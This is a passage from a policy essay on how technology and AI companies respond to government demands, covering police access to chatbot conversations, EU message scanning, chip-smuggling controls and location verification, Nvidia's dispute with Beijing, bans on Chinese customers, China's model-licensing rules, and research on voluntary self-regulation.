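| For conversations and other content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

The first column comes from an OpenAI report and the second from the company's transparency page. OpenAI answers such requests only on valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests. More users and more publicity would explain some of the increase. But police also have a reason to ask for chats when they know that a company reads them, and the Tumbler Ridge case made it public that OpenAI does.

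### Voluntary scanning in Europe

The European Union has debated a narrower kind of monitoring for longer, the scanning of private messages for child abuse images. EU privacy rules generally bar providers from inspecting private messages without consent. In December 2020 those rules began to cover webmail and messaging apps, and Facebook stopped scanning its European users' messages. Reports about Europe to the American clearinghouse fell by 58 percent over the next 18 weeks.

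In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary law that let companies voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent regulation under which a court or independent authority could order a provider to search for known abuse images, new ones and attempts to groom children. The orders could apply to end-to-end encrypted services, whose providers cannot read the messages.

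The Commission's main argument was that voluntary scanning was too uneven. A single company had submitted up to 95 percent of the reports in 2020. The companies that scanned had therefore shown that scanning was practical and that most of their competitors would not do it unprompted, which were two of the best arguments for compelling the rest.

Yet three years later, scanning was still not compulsory. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to limit scanning orders to suspects and to exempt end-to-end encryption, but the member governments could not agree on a position. Signal, an encrypted messenger, said it would leave Europe rather than scan, and Germany came out against the plan in October 2025. The following month the governments agreed on a position that dropped compulsory scanning and would make permanent the exemption that allows voluntary scanning. It also required the Commission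 to reconsider compulsion later.

The temporary law, which the EU had already extended once, was due to expire on 3 April 2026. In March, Parliament refused to extend it again on the terms offered, and it lapsed. The permanent regulation was still being negotiated that spring. Without an exemption, a company that scans private messages in Europe risks breaking the privacy rules, even if it has good reasons.

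Voluntary scanning partly did both things people expected of it. It prepared the case for compulsory scanning in 2022, and in 2025 it gave governments that could not agree on compulsion a fallback. Resistance to a mandate came mostly from encrypted services, security researchers and a few governments, which objected because of encryption. Facebook and the other companies that scanned did little to prevent a mandate, and their cooperation would probably have led to one if others had not refused.

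### Why American law rewards voluntary searches

In the United States, whether a company searches voluntarily also affects whether the evidence can be used in court. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies, and judges can exclude evidence from an illegal search. Federal law requires providers to report the child abuse images they find but states that they need not look for any, and courts have relied on the absence of a duty to search when ruling that a company's scanning is a private act.

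If Congress required companies to scan, a defendant could argue that the company had searched on the government's behalf, without a warrant or any suspicion. A court might then exclude the evidence. A voluntary search avoids this problem, which gives officials a good reason to prefer persuasion to a mandate.

Voluntary monitoring can leave users with less protection than a court order would. To get one person's conversations with a warrant, police must name the account and convince a judge that there is probable cause, and the defendant may challenge the warrant later. When a company voluntarily reads conversations and sends them to police, no judge has to approve it, and the user has very little to challenge. Extending duties like those in the 1994 wiretap law to AI companies would at least come with statutory limits.

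Two rulings limit this. In 2016 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, treated the clearinghouse as part of the government and ruled that it had conducted a search by opening an email that the provider had flagged but not read. In 2021 another appeals court required police to get a warrant before opening files that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant for such files.

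Police may repeat a private search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. OpenAI's staff read a conversation before they refer it to the police. Officers who then read the same conversation probably do not need a warrant, because they learn nothing the company had not already seen. This human review protects users from a faulty filter, but it also removes one of their few constitutional defences.

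Compulsion does not have to come from a statute. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that drug tests on railway workers could count as government searches even where federal rules allowed the tests without requiring them, because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results. If an American official threatened a chatbot company as Fraser threatened OpenAI, defence lawyers could make a similar argument. They would probably lose if the company could show it was already monitoring for its own reasons, as OpenAI was by June 2025. Canada also protects against unreasonable search, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this protection among the rights the bill engages.

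## Restricting AI services and chips by country

A chatbot company can read what its users write, but many government demands depend on a customer's location or ownership. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to block Chinese customers, and China allows only approved models to serve its public. Chips are harder to control than AI services because a buyer can move them after the sale.

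### How chips reach China

Smugglers usually start with a legal purchase. A shell company or distributor in a third country, often Malaysia, imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, to 10,000. In 2025 the *Financial Times* found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

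Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had previously said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that his earlier statement was a lie. Nvidia had stopped selling to the Singapore company Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that it "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

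Such inspections can raise suspicion about a customer, but they do not find the missing chips. Rehman adds that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits.

### Finding a chip by its reply time

Satellite positioning does not work well for locating chips, because the signals are too weak to reach into a data centre and are easy to fake. Researchers favour a method that measures time, which needs a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, and a chip that can prove its identity. Recent Nvidia processors can do this because each one holds a secret key for signing messages.

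The landmark sends the chip a message, which the chip signs and sends back. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the reply took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km from Singapore. The nearest Chinese province is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds.

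The chip is normally much closer than the limit, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. An owner cannot make a reply arrive sooner, and delaying it only makes the chip look farther away. An owner could cheat more effectively by extracting the key and having another machine in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. The check therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

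Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of chip location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is more than enough to show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so showing the same there would require a nearby landmark server that gets an answer from the chip within about 1.5 milliseconds.

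IAPS estimated that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is small compared with the $1 billion of chips smuggled in a single quarter.

A location check on a chip in Malaysia cannot detect that a Chinese company is renting it over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in November 2026 by requiring overseas data centres to get an American licence if they supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

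### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer, first wanted both to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper licence, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports. The bill he and other members introduced in May 2025 focused on verifying location.

Industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that July, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a review of their technical feasibility first. The bill's text changed considerably over the next year. The comparison below draws on Rehman's reading of the 2025 and March 2026 versions and on *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version that the bill's House sponsor offered as an amendment to the defence bill.

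| Provision | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First security requirement for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Companies report suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year, and by June only if the Commerce Department chooses |
| Review of stronger mechanisms | After one year | After two years |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

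The 2026 text also requires the kind of review the industry had asked for, in which Commerce must study which mechanisms are feasible and consult companies in the supply chain before it writes the rule. It can then choose among site audits, sworn inventories from trusted American operators, and landmark checks, and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

Supporters of the bill cite its text to answer fears of remote shutdown. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that backs the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under Huizenga's weaker wording, nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary" to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or a physical change to the hardware. Congress would therefore not be ordering these measures, but the same list preserves the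 Secretary's other powers under export control law, which the department used creatively against Anthropic in June 2026.

The bill also schedules reviews that could expand its requirements, whereas such controls usually expand without a plan. Two years after enactment, and every year for three years after that, the Commerce Department must study improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. It may then make them compulsory. In the bill's favour, the department must also weigh the cost of each method and the risk that it creates new weaknesses, and it may waive the rules if foreign chips without such mechanisms are taking customers from American ones.

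### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had weakened to meet American export limits. According to an excerpt in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator spoke of "serious security issues" and, citing American AI experts, said that Nvidia's chips could reveal their location and be switched off remotely. No law required location checks at the time, but a bill in Congress and remarks by its supporters had been enough to prompt the accusation.

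A week later Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia said that its processors had none of these features and never should, because a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip as proof that built-in access fails. Nvidia described the chip's flaws as openings for malicious outsiders, but the best-known one let users shut out the police.

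In most of its statement, Nvidia attacks something the bill did not require. A landmark check measures a delay and does not touch the data on the chip, whereas Clipper gave officials a way to listen to calls. But Nvidia had some reason for alarm, since Foster's first plan would have let a regulator decide whether a chip could start. The Clipper comparison is also commercially sound, because foreign buyers did avoid products that American officials could open. Nvidia's denial did little to help it in China, where officials were soon urging companies not to buy the H20. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext.

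In its statement, Nvidia distinguished hardware controls from optional software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent", which left the company one way to cooperate. By December 2025 it was developing such software. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, described an agent that customers install to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. Nvidia did not formally confirm that the agent could locate a chip, but Reuters reported that it would estimate location from the timing of signals to Nvidia's servers.

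The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, a small share of the millions that Nvidia sells each year. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neocloud" providers outside the United States (companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power), but it gave no start date. The tool lets these providers prove to American auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. The requirement does not change the hardware, but it makes the software mandatory for these customers, and the software being optional was half of the distinction that Nvidia drew in 2025.

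The announcement came three days before Huang's Senate hearing, too late to keep chip legislation from advancing. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had agreed by 3 December to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed that day. Congress was expected to publish the final text within days. As of 5 December it had not passed the bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

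The Chip Security Act is the mildest of the three for Nvidia. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. This is a cruder control than tracking because it applies to every Chinese buyer, honest or not. Tracking can detect chips that leave the permitted route, but the ban also addresses objections in Congress to sales that the administration would permit. If Nvidia had dropped its long refusal and had a working tracker in 2025, that would not have met those objections, although it might have given the company more credibility at the hearing, where Scott asked whether such firms could be trusted "without perpetual oversight".

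In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to have an earlier chip measure removed from that year's defence bill. Industry lobbying probably also helped soften the 2026 text of the Chip Security Act. Refusing therefore lowered the burden of the eventual law (D in the first section), an effect that supporters of early compliance expect from accommodation. Fleet Intelligence may lower it further if Commerce accepts the tool as one of the permitted mechanisms.

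Nvidia has not found a position that satisfies both governments, because Washington wants it to show that it can locate a chip and Beijing wants it to show that it cannot. Nvidia can reduce the conflict by leaving the software off chips it sells legally in China, and it said it planned to publish the agent's source code for anyone to inspect. Neither step would do much to reassure an official who suspects that the capability is in the hardware, because the identity key is there. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy condemned the three bills together in July 2026 and accused Washington of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade.

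The market this diplomacy was protecting has shrunk. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the strongest chip it was licensed to sell in China, and has told investors not to expect revenue from the country, though less advanced products still earned it $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter. Buyers elsewhere now matter more to the company, and they may wonder whether Washington will always use the tool only against smugglers.

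### Bans that developers chose

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, but Chinese programmers could still connect their products to its models through its API. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed them that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting 9 July. Baidu, Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu offered these customers free credits and help switching to their services. The block left a large gap, because Microsoft kept selling access to OpenAI's models to businesses in China.

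Anthropic went further in September 2025. It already refused customers in China, and now it also refused any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in an unsupported country, wherever the company operated. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train rival models. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

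Neither company named a government demand as its reason, so these are not pure cases of complying in advance. But both could see what officials were considering. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed that cloud companies identify foreign customers who train large models, and that May a House committee approved a bill to allow export controls on AI systems. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. That rule covered goods and technology rather than chatbots, and the department suspended it in November 2025 during a trade truce with China. Anthropic had anticipated the form of the next control almost exactly, but officials probably did not copy it, since the US Treasury had used a 50 percent test in its sanctions for years.

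If the bans were meant to spare developers stricter government controls, they failed. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic covered every foreign national, whoever employed them. The ban may even have worked against Anthropic by giving officials a standard that the company did not always meet. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract answers from Claude on a huge scale. The disclosure was good evidence that a determined Chinese user could get past a company's own checks. Officials later had similar suspicions about Mythos.

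The ownership test was nonetheless far better designed than the government's. Companies must usually register their owners, so a seller can look them up, but it cannot look up a user's nationality. If the department had asked for stricter ownership checks in June, Anthropic could have obeyed without switching off the models for everyone. Nothing public suggests that officials considered this, and the speed of the order left little time to ask.

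OpenAI's experience is harder to interpret. The government never issued the company an export order, but it did ask it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. OpenAI's block on China two years earlier does not seem to have helped or hurt it.

### China's rules for models

China restricts which AI models may serve people inside the country. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including services run from abroad, but exempt research and internal company use. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Any service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of 2024, the internet regulator had registered 302 services.

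For the assessment, a technical standard from February 2024 requires the developer to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. It must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which the model must refuse 95 percent, and another 500 that the model should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 percent. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive, and a blanket rule like the one Bing's search engine applies to Xi Jinping's surname would do badly.

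In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download, which let testers compare the model's behavior in DeepSeek's own app and elsewhere. In the app, R1 sometimes began to answer a question about a forbidden subject before the text was replaced by an apology. The deletions stopped when American companies hosted the model, because the filter was part of the app. But much of the censorship remained. Promptfoo, an American firm that tests AI systems, sent R1 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and the model refused about 85 percent of them.

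The effect of state controls can depend on a user's language as well as their location. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from China's Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. CAISI is part of a government that competes with Chinese AI companies, but anyone with the model's weights can repeat its test. If the result holds generally, China's rules affect people in Toronto or Kuala Lumpur who use Chinese models in Chinese much more than people abroad who use them in other languages.

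The rules affected Apple, whose AI features for the iPhone rely on its own models and, for some requests, on ChatGPT. China had approved neither. A senior Chinese regulator told the *Financial Times* in November 2024 that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with a local one. Apple talked to several, including Baidu, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple had chosen his company. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's software would run on top of Apple's models and filter their output. Google did its own censoring in China in 2006, whereas Apple was preparing to have a Chinese partner do it.

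In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that White House officials and members of a House committee on China had questioned Apple about the deal because they feared it would improve Alibaba's AI and spread chatbots subject to Chinese censorship. The following month the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese regulator was holding up approval because of the trade dispute with the United States. Apple had accepted China's terms but still could not launch the features. Even when a company complies with a licensing rule, the regulator can delay approval for as long as it finds the delay useful.

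### What a change of policy can undo

Some of these restrictions would be much harder to remove than others, and the difficulty depends less on their legal form than on where engineers put the control.

| Restriction | Where it sits | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans | Account and ownership checks | The company changes its terms |
| Fleet Intelligence | Software on the customer's machines | Nvidia drops the requirement and customers remove the software |
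| A chip's identity key | Hardware | Nobody can remove it from chips already sold |
| Filters in Chinese chatbot apps | Software around the model | The provider switches them off |
| Political training in a Chinese model | Weights | Someone retrains the model |

The key in the hardware does nothing until a landmark server sends it a message, though it sounds like the worst of these. Nvidia put it there for ordinary security reasons, so it would remain if the Chip Security Act were repealed. Repeal would end the location checks, but a later government could easily restart them. A leftover kill switch would be much worse, because a thief who found out how to trigger it could disable other people's machines. The limit on hardware changes in Huizenga's text therefore matters more than the longer deadlines that the industry also won.

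Published weights fall in between. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 300 censored subjects, and reported that the model still reasoned as well as before. Users of a closed model cannot retrain it, but anyone with R1's weights and some money can, and the Chinese government cannot stop them. The original copies stay in circulation, though, and many people who build products on them will never test what the model says about Tiananmen.

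The bans on Chinese customers may be the hardest to reverse in practice, even though they are formally the easiest to lift. OpenAI could reopen its API to China tomorrow if Beijing allowed it, but the programmers it turned away in 2024 have had more than two years to build on Chinese models, some of which are now the best that anyone can download. China's approval rules would still keep ChatGPT from the Chinese public, so an American developer that changed its mind would get back only part of what it gave up.

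## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares 21 disputes over state-demanded controls. The fifth column lists the tests by which the outcome was cruder than the original request.

| Case | What the government wanted | The company's answer | What followed | Cruder than the request? | Did the control grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T and Clipper, 1993 | Phone encryption that police could unlock | Agreed | One large government order | No | No, defunct by 1996 |
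| Lotus Notes, 1996 | Access to exported encryption | Gave up 24 bits of each key | Permission to export 64-bit keys | No | No |
| Key recovery, 1996–98 | Promises to build in police access | Some firms promised, others refused | Refusers stayed at 40 bits until the end of 1998 | No | No, dropped in 1998 |
| US wiretap law, 1994 | Wiretap access in every network | Phone companies cooperated and EFF negotiated | A narrower law | No | Yes, to broadband |
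| Lavabit, 2013 | One user's metadata | Refused, then offered too little | An order for keys to all customers' traffic | Yes: people, security | No, the company closed |
| Apple and the San Bernardino phone, 2016 | Software to unlock a phone | Refused | The FBI bought a flaw | Only on notice | Yes, police widely bought unlocking tools |
| Apple's photo scanner, 2021 | Some way around encryption | Designed a scanner, then dropped it | No mandate | No | Never released |
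| Apple in Britain, 2025 | Readable iCloud data from everywhere | Withdrew a setting and went to a tribunal | A notice limited to British users | No | No, it shrank |
| Yahoo in China, 2002–05 | Censorship and user data | Complied | Prison for four users | No | Unclear |
| Google in China, 2006–14 | Censored search | Complied, then refused in 2010 | A full block from 2014 | Yes: people | Yes |
| Bing in China | Censored search | Complied | Bing stayed | No | Yes |
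| LinkedIn in China, 2014–23 | Censored posts and profiles | Complied | LinkedIn closed the service | No | Yes |
| Apple in China, from 2017 | App removals, local data storage | Complied | Apple kept selling | No | Yes |
| Telegram in Russia, 2017–26 | Keys for six phone numbers | Refused | A block of 20 million addresses, then a second block in 2026 | Yes: people | Yes |
| Five compliant services in Russia | Registration, filtering, data or deletions | Complied | Russia later blocked three, at least in part | Yes: people | Yes |
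| Facebook in Europe | Searches of private messages | Searched voluntarily | A proposed mandate, dropped in 2025 | No | No |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | No limits on lawful military use | Refused on two points | Sanctions across the government | Yes: people, notice | No, a court cut them back |
| Anthropic's Fable 5, 2026 | Withdrawal or repair | Declined to withdraw | An 18-day export order | Disputed | Yes, to future models |
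| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 2026 | A launch limited to approved partners | Agreed | A public launch after 13 days | No | Partly, in the September accord |
| OpenAI and Canada, 2026 | Earlier reports to the police | Agreed | A bill with guidelines | No | Yes, the threshold fell |
| Nvidia and chip location, 2025–26 | Proof of where chips are | Refused, then offered software | A softened bill, close to passage | No, so far | Yes, software required abroad |

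Nine of these cases include a refusal. In four, a cruder control followed: Lavabit's, Google's, Telegram's and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. No cruder control followed Apple's refusals in 2016 and in Britain, Nvidia's (so far), or those of the firms that would not promise key recovery. How to classify the ninth case, over Fable 5, depends on whose account of the phone calls is right.

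Thirteen cases include an accommodation. Nobody extended the four bargains struck by AT&T, Lotus, Facebook and the firms that promised key recovery. Six grew: the 1994 wiretap bargain, those of Bing, LinkedIn and Apple in China, those of the compliant services in Russia, and OpenAI's arrangement with Canada. The other three are hard to classify. Yahoo soon handed its Chinese business to Alibaba, Apple never released its scanner, and OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 ended on time but wider commitments followed.

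The companies' cooperation had little to do with why four of the bargains lasted. The American encryption policies collapsed largely because other firms fought them, and Europe's scanning mandate stalled because encrypted services and a few governments objected.

### Why the count proves little

Newspapers and historians record fights, so they rarely record a bargain that works. Suppose 100 companies quietly accept a government's demand, and the government later comes back for more in 20 cases. If reporters learn of one in twenty of the 80 bargains that held and half of the 20 that grew, the public record will contain 4 that held and 10 that grew. About 71 percent of the recorded bargains will have gone wrong, compared with 20 percent of all the bargains.

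These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. The public knows about the phone companies' committee with the FBI because a congressman described it in a memo, and about Britain's notice to Apple because somebody leaked it. There must be other cases that never became public.

Some refusals are also forgotten because nothing dramatic followed. In 2018 Google held a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to analyse drone footage with image recognition. Lee and colleagues recount that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and a dozen resigned. Google declined to renew the contract, and the Pentagon did not blacklist the company. Google was giving up the work, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep both its contract and its conditions, which may be harder for a customer to accept. Lee and colleagues think the Pentagon concluded from Maven that voluntary cooperation was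 fragile and became more coercive. If so, Google's refusal contributed to the Pentagon's harsher treatment of Anthropic eight years later.

Governments also press hardest where they already intend to act, so a refusal and a harsh control can occur together without one causing the other. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were not seriously frightened by Fable 5 and were continuing their feud with Anthropic over military use. That is a guess about motives, but the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before the model's launch. A company in that position might face the same control whether it agreed or refused. Counting its case as evidence about p, the chance of an imposed control after a refusal, would then make refusing look riskier than it is.

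Companies also choose which demands to fight. In 2016 Apple could afford excellent lawyers and had a good legal argument. A smaller company with a weaker argument would probably have given in, so the refusals on record come disproportionately from companies that expected to win or cared enough to accept losing. Those that expected to win make refusing look safer than it would be for an ordinary company.

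These biases run in different directions, and nobody knows their size. Even without them, there are very few cases. If the eight refusals with a clear outcome were a random sample, finding cruder controls in four of them would be compatible with a true rate from about 16 to 84 percent. The cases are also not independent, since Apple accounts for four rows and OpenAI knew of Anthropic's example.

### What seems to separate the outcomes

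All four companies that met a cruder control had refused a government that already had a statute it could use. Lavabit faced a law requiring technical assistance, Google and Telegram faced licensing and decryption rules, and the Pentagon had two procurement laws, although a judge held that one of them did not fit. In San Bernardino the FBI had only a general law from 1789. The main exception is Apple in Britain, which faced the clearest legal power of all but got a narrower demand because Washington objected. An existing legal power seems nearly necessary for a cruder control but doesn't guarantee one.

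Officials can sometimes impose controls under laws that were not thought to allow them. Just Security pointed out that the executive order of 2 June 2026 cited no statute that would support licensing, and argued that courts would immediately block any permit system without one. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to much the same effect, contrary to its own published opinions on remote software, and withdrew the controls before any court had ruled.

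Court review mattered most where the government's legal case was weak. Judge Lin suspended most of the sanctions on Anthropic within a month, and a Brooklyn judge refused to make Apple unlock a phone. But Telegram lost in about 20 minutes, and Lavabit lost its appeal because its owner had not raised its argument in time. Courts can also be too slow to help, even in a good case. Anthropic switched off both its models within five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, and a lawsuit filed eleven days later was still pending when the controls ended.

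Alternatives to a company's product can help or hurt the company. Foreign rivals helped American encryption firms in the 1990s, because Washington did not want those rivals to win the customers. Baidu made Google easier for Beijing to block, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. An alternative therefore strengthens a company when the government does not want customers to switch to it. Many Telegram users could reach the same service through a VPN, which undid the first block but only reduced the effect of the second.

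Companies rarely acted together, but the few times they did give some reason to think that joint refusal can work. Industry's warnings about lost sales helped to end the encryption limits, even though many firms had joined the Key Recovery Alliance. Other technology companies filed briefs supporting Apple in 2016. In February 2026, by contrast, Hegseth could tell Amodei that no other vendor had objected, and OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the sanctions. Six AI developers have jointly accepted a government demand, agreeing under the September accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, but no group of them has yet refused one, so how a government would respond is unknown.

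Whether a control is a reversible policy or a permanent technical feature has less effect on whether a cruder control arrives than on what happens afterwards. The weak export modes remained in web software for more than fifteen years after the law ended, while OpenAI's list of approved partners disappeared in 13 days. But a policy that is easy to undo is also easy to tighten. OpenAI lowered its threshold for telling the police by rewriting its criteria, without rebuilding anything. Reversibility protects users only if somebody has a reason to reverse the policy, and for reports to the police most of the pressure is against reversing it.

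Nine refusals are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, particularly because the conditions often occur together. Governments with sweeping statutes also tend to have compliant courts and favoured domestic suppliers. The government's legal power is the best supported of the five, because it fits all four cruder outcomes and because the outcome for Apple changed with it between 2016 and 2025, while the company stayed much the same.

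### Research on self-regulation

Economists have modelled the same bet for polluting industries, where the threat is that voters might campaign for a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), firms first decide how much to restrain themselves. Voters then decide whether a campaign is worth the effort and expense of learning about the problem, organising and lobbying.

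Suppose a campaign would cost voters 10 and produce a law worth 30 to them, leaving them 20 better off. If the firms first make a modest cut in pollution worth 22 to the voters, the same law would add only 8. That is less than the campaign would cost, so the voters don't campaign. They gain 22 instead of 20, and the firms also do better because they avoid the stricter law.

The firms win by making their opponents better off, whether or not a law passes, rather than by making politics harder for them, as a business might do to deter a competitor. Their opponents then have less to gain from fighting.

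Early restraint is worthwhile for the firms only when a campaign's cost is neither too low nor too high. If a campaign cost 2, the firms would have to offer more than 28 of the 30 to prevent it, and might as well wait for the law. If it cost 35, nobody would campaign and the firms would not need to act.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Where the threat rose, firms reduced their releases. This supports the claim that firms respond to a threat, but it doesn't show that these reductions prevented any laws.

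Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary restraint by companies discourages people from seeking laws. They ran separate experiments on how voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much harsher rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Malhotra attributes this to companies signalling that they are dealing with the problem themselves, which makes an onerous law seem unnecessary (Stanford GSB, 2019).

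The experiments make the causal claim much more believable because they varied what companies did, which rules out the selection problems that weaken the table's evidence. But they measured what people said they would support, and legislatures also respond to lobbying, elections and accidents. The result also has a downside for the public, because if a modest programme is enough to stop people asking for a strong law, the industry can avoid that law with little effort. Hashim made this complaint about Anthropic's draft bill. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model by Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, finds a similar trade-off, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves on administrative costs but causes delay.

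AI companies may find the public harder to satisfy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority, whatever the AI was for. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People who prefer government authority might still be satisfied by a good voluntary scheme, but the companies' record so far gives them little reason to be.

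### What AI companies did with their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on those commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed 76 percent of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their colleagues.

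The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Low scores may partly reflect secrecy, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything and a careful company might keep its security arrangements private. But the White House had set up no way to check, so outsiders could not tell whether a company was careful or negligent.

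Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group for the largest developers, averaged 74 percent, while the others averaged 41 percent. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, voluntary action worked best when a whole industry took part, but the AI industry's record was very uneven.

The commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues. Three months after the first seven companies signed, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act requiring disclosures from AI developers. Republicans and industry considered it an overreach at the time, according to Axios. The commitments have lasted longer than the order.

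Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit on the indicator for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let a federal institute, now called CAISI, test their models. In June 2026, officials restricted releases by the same two companies. This was more likely because they had the most capable models than because they had been open with the government, but their openness did not exempt them.

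In the next round of promises, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and reported that some developers seemed to have weakened their commitments without explanation.

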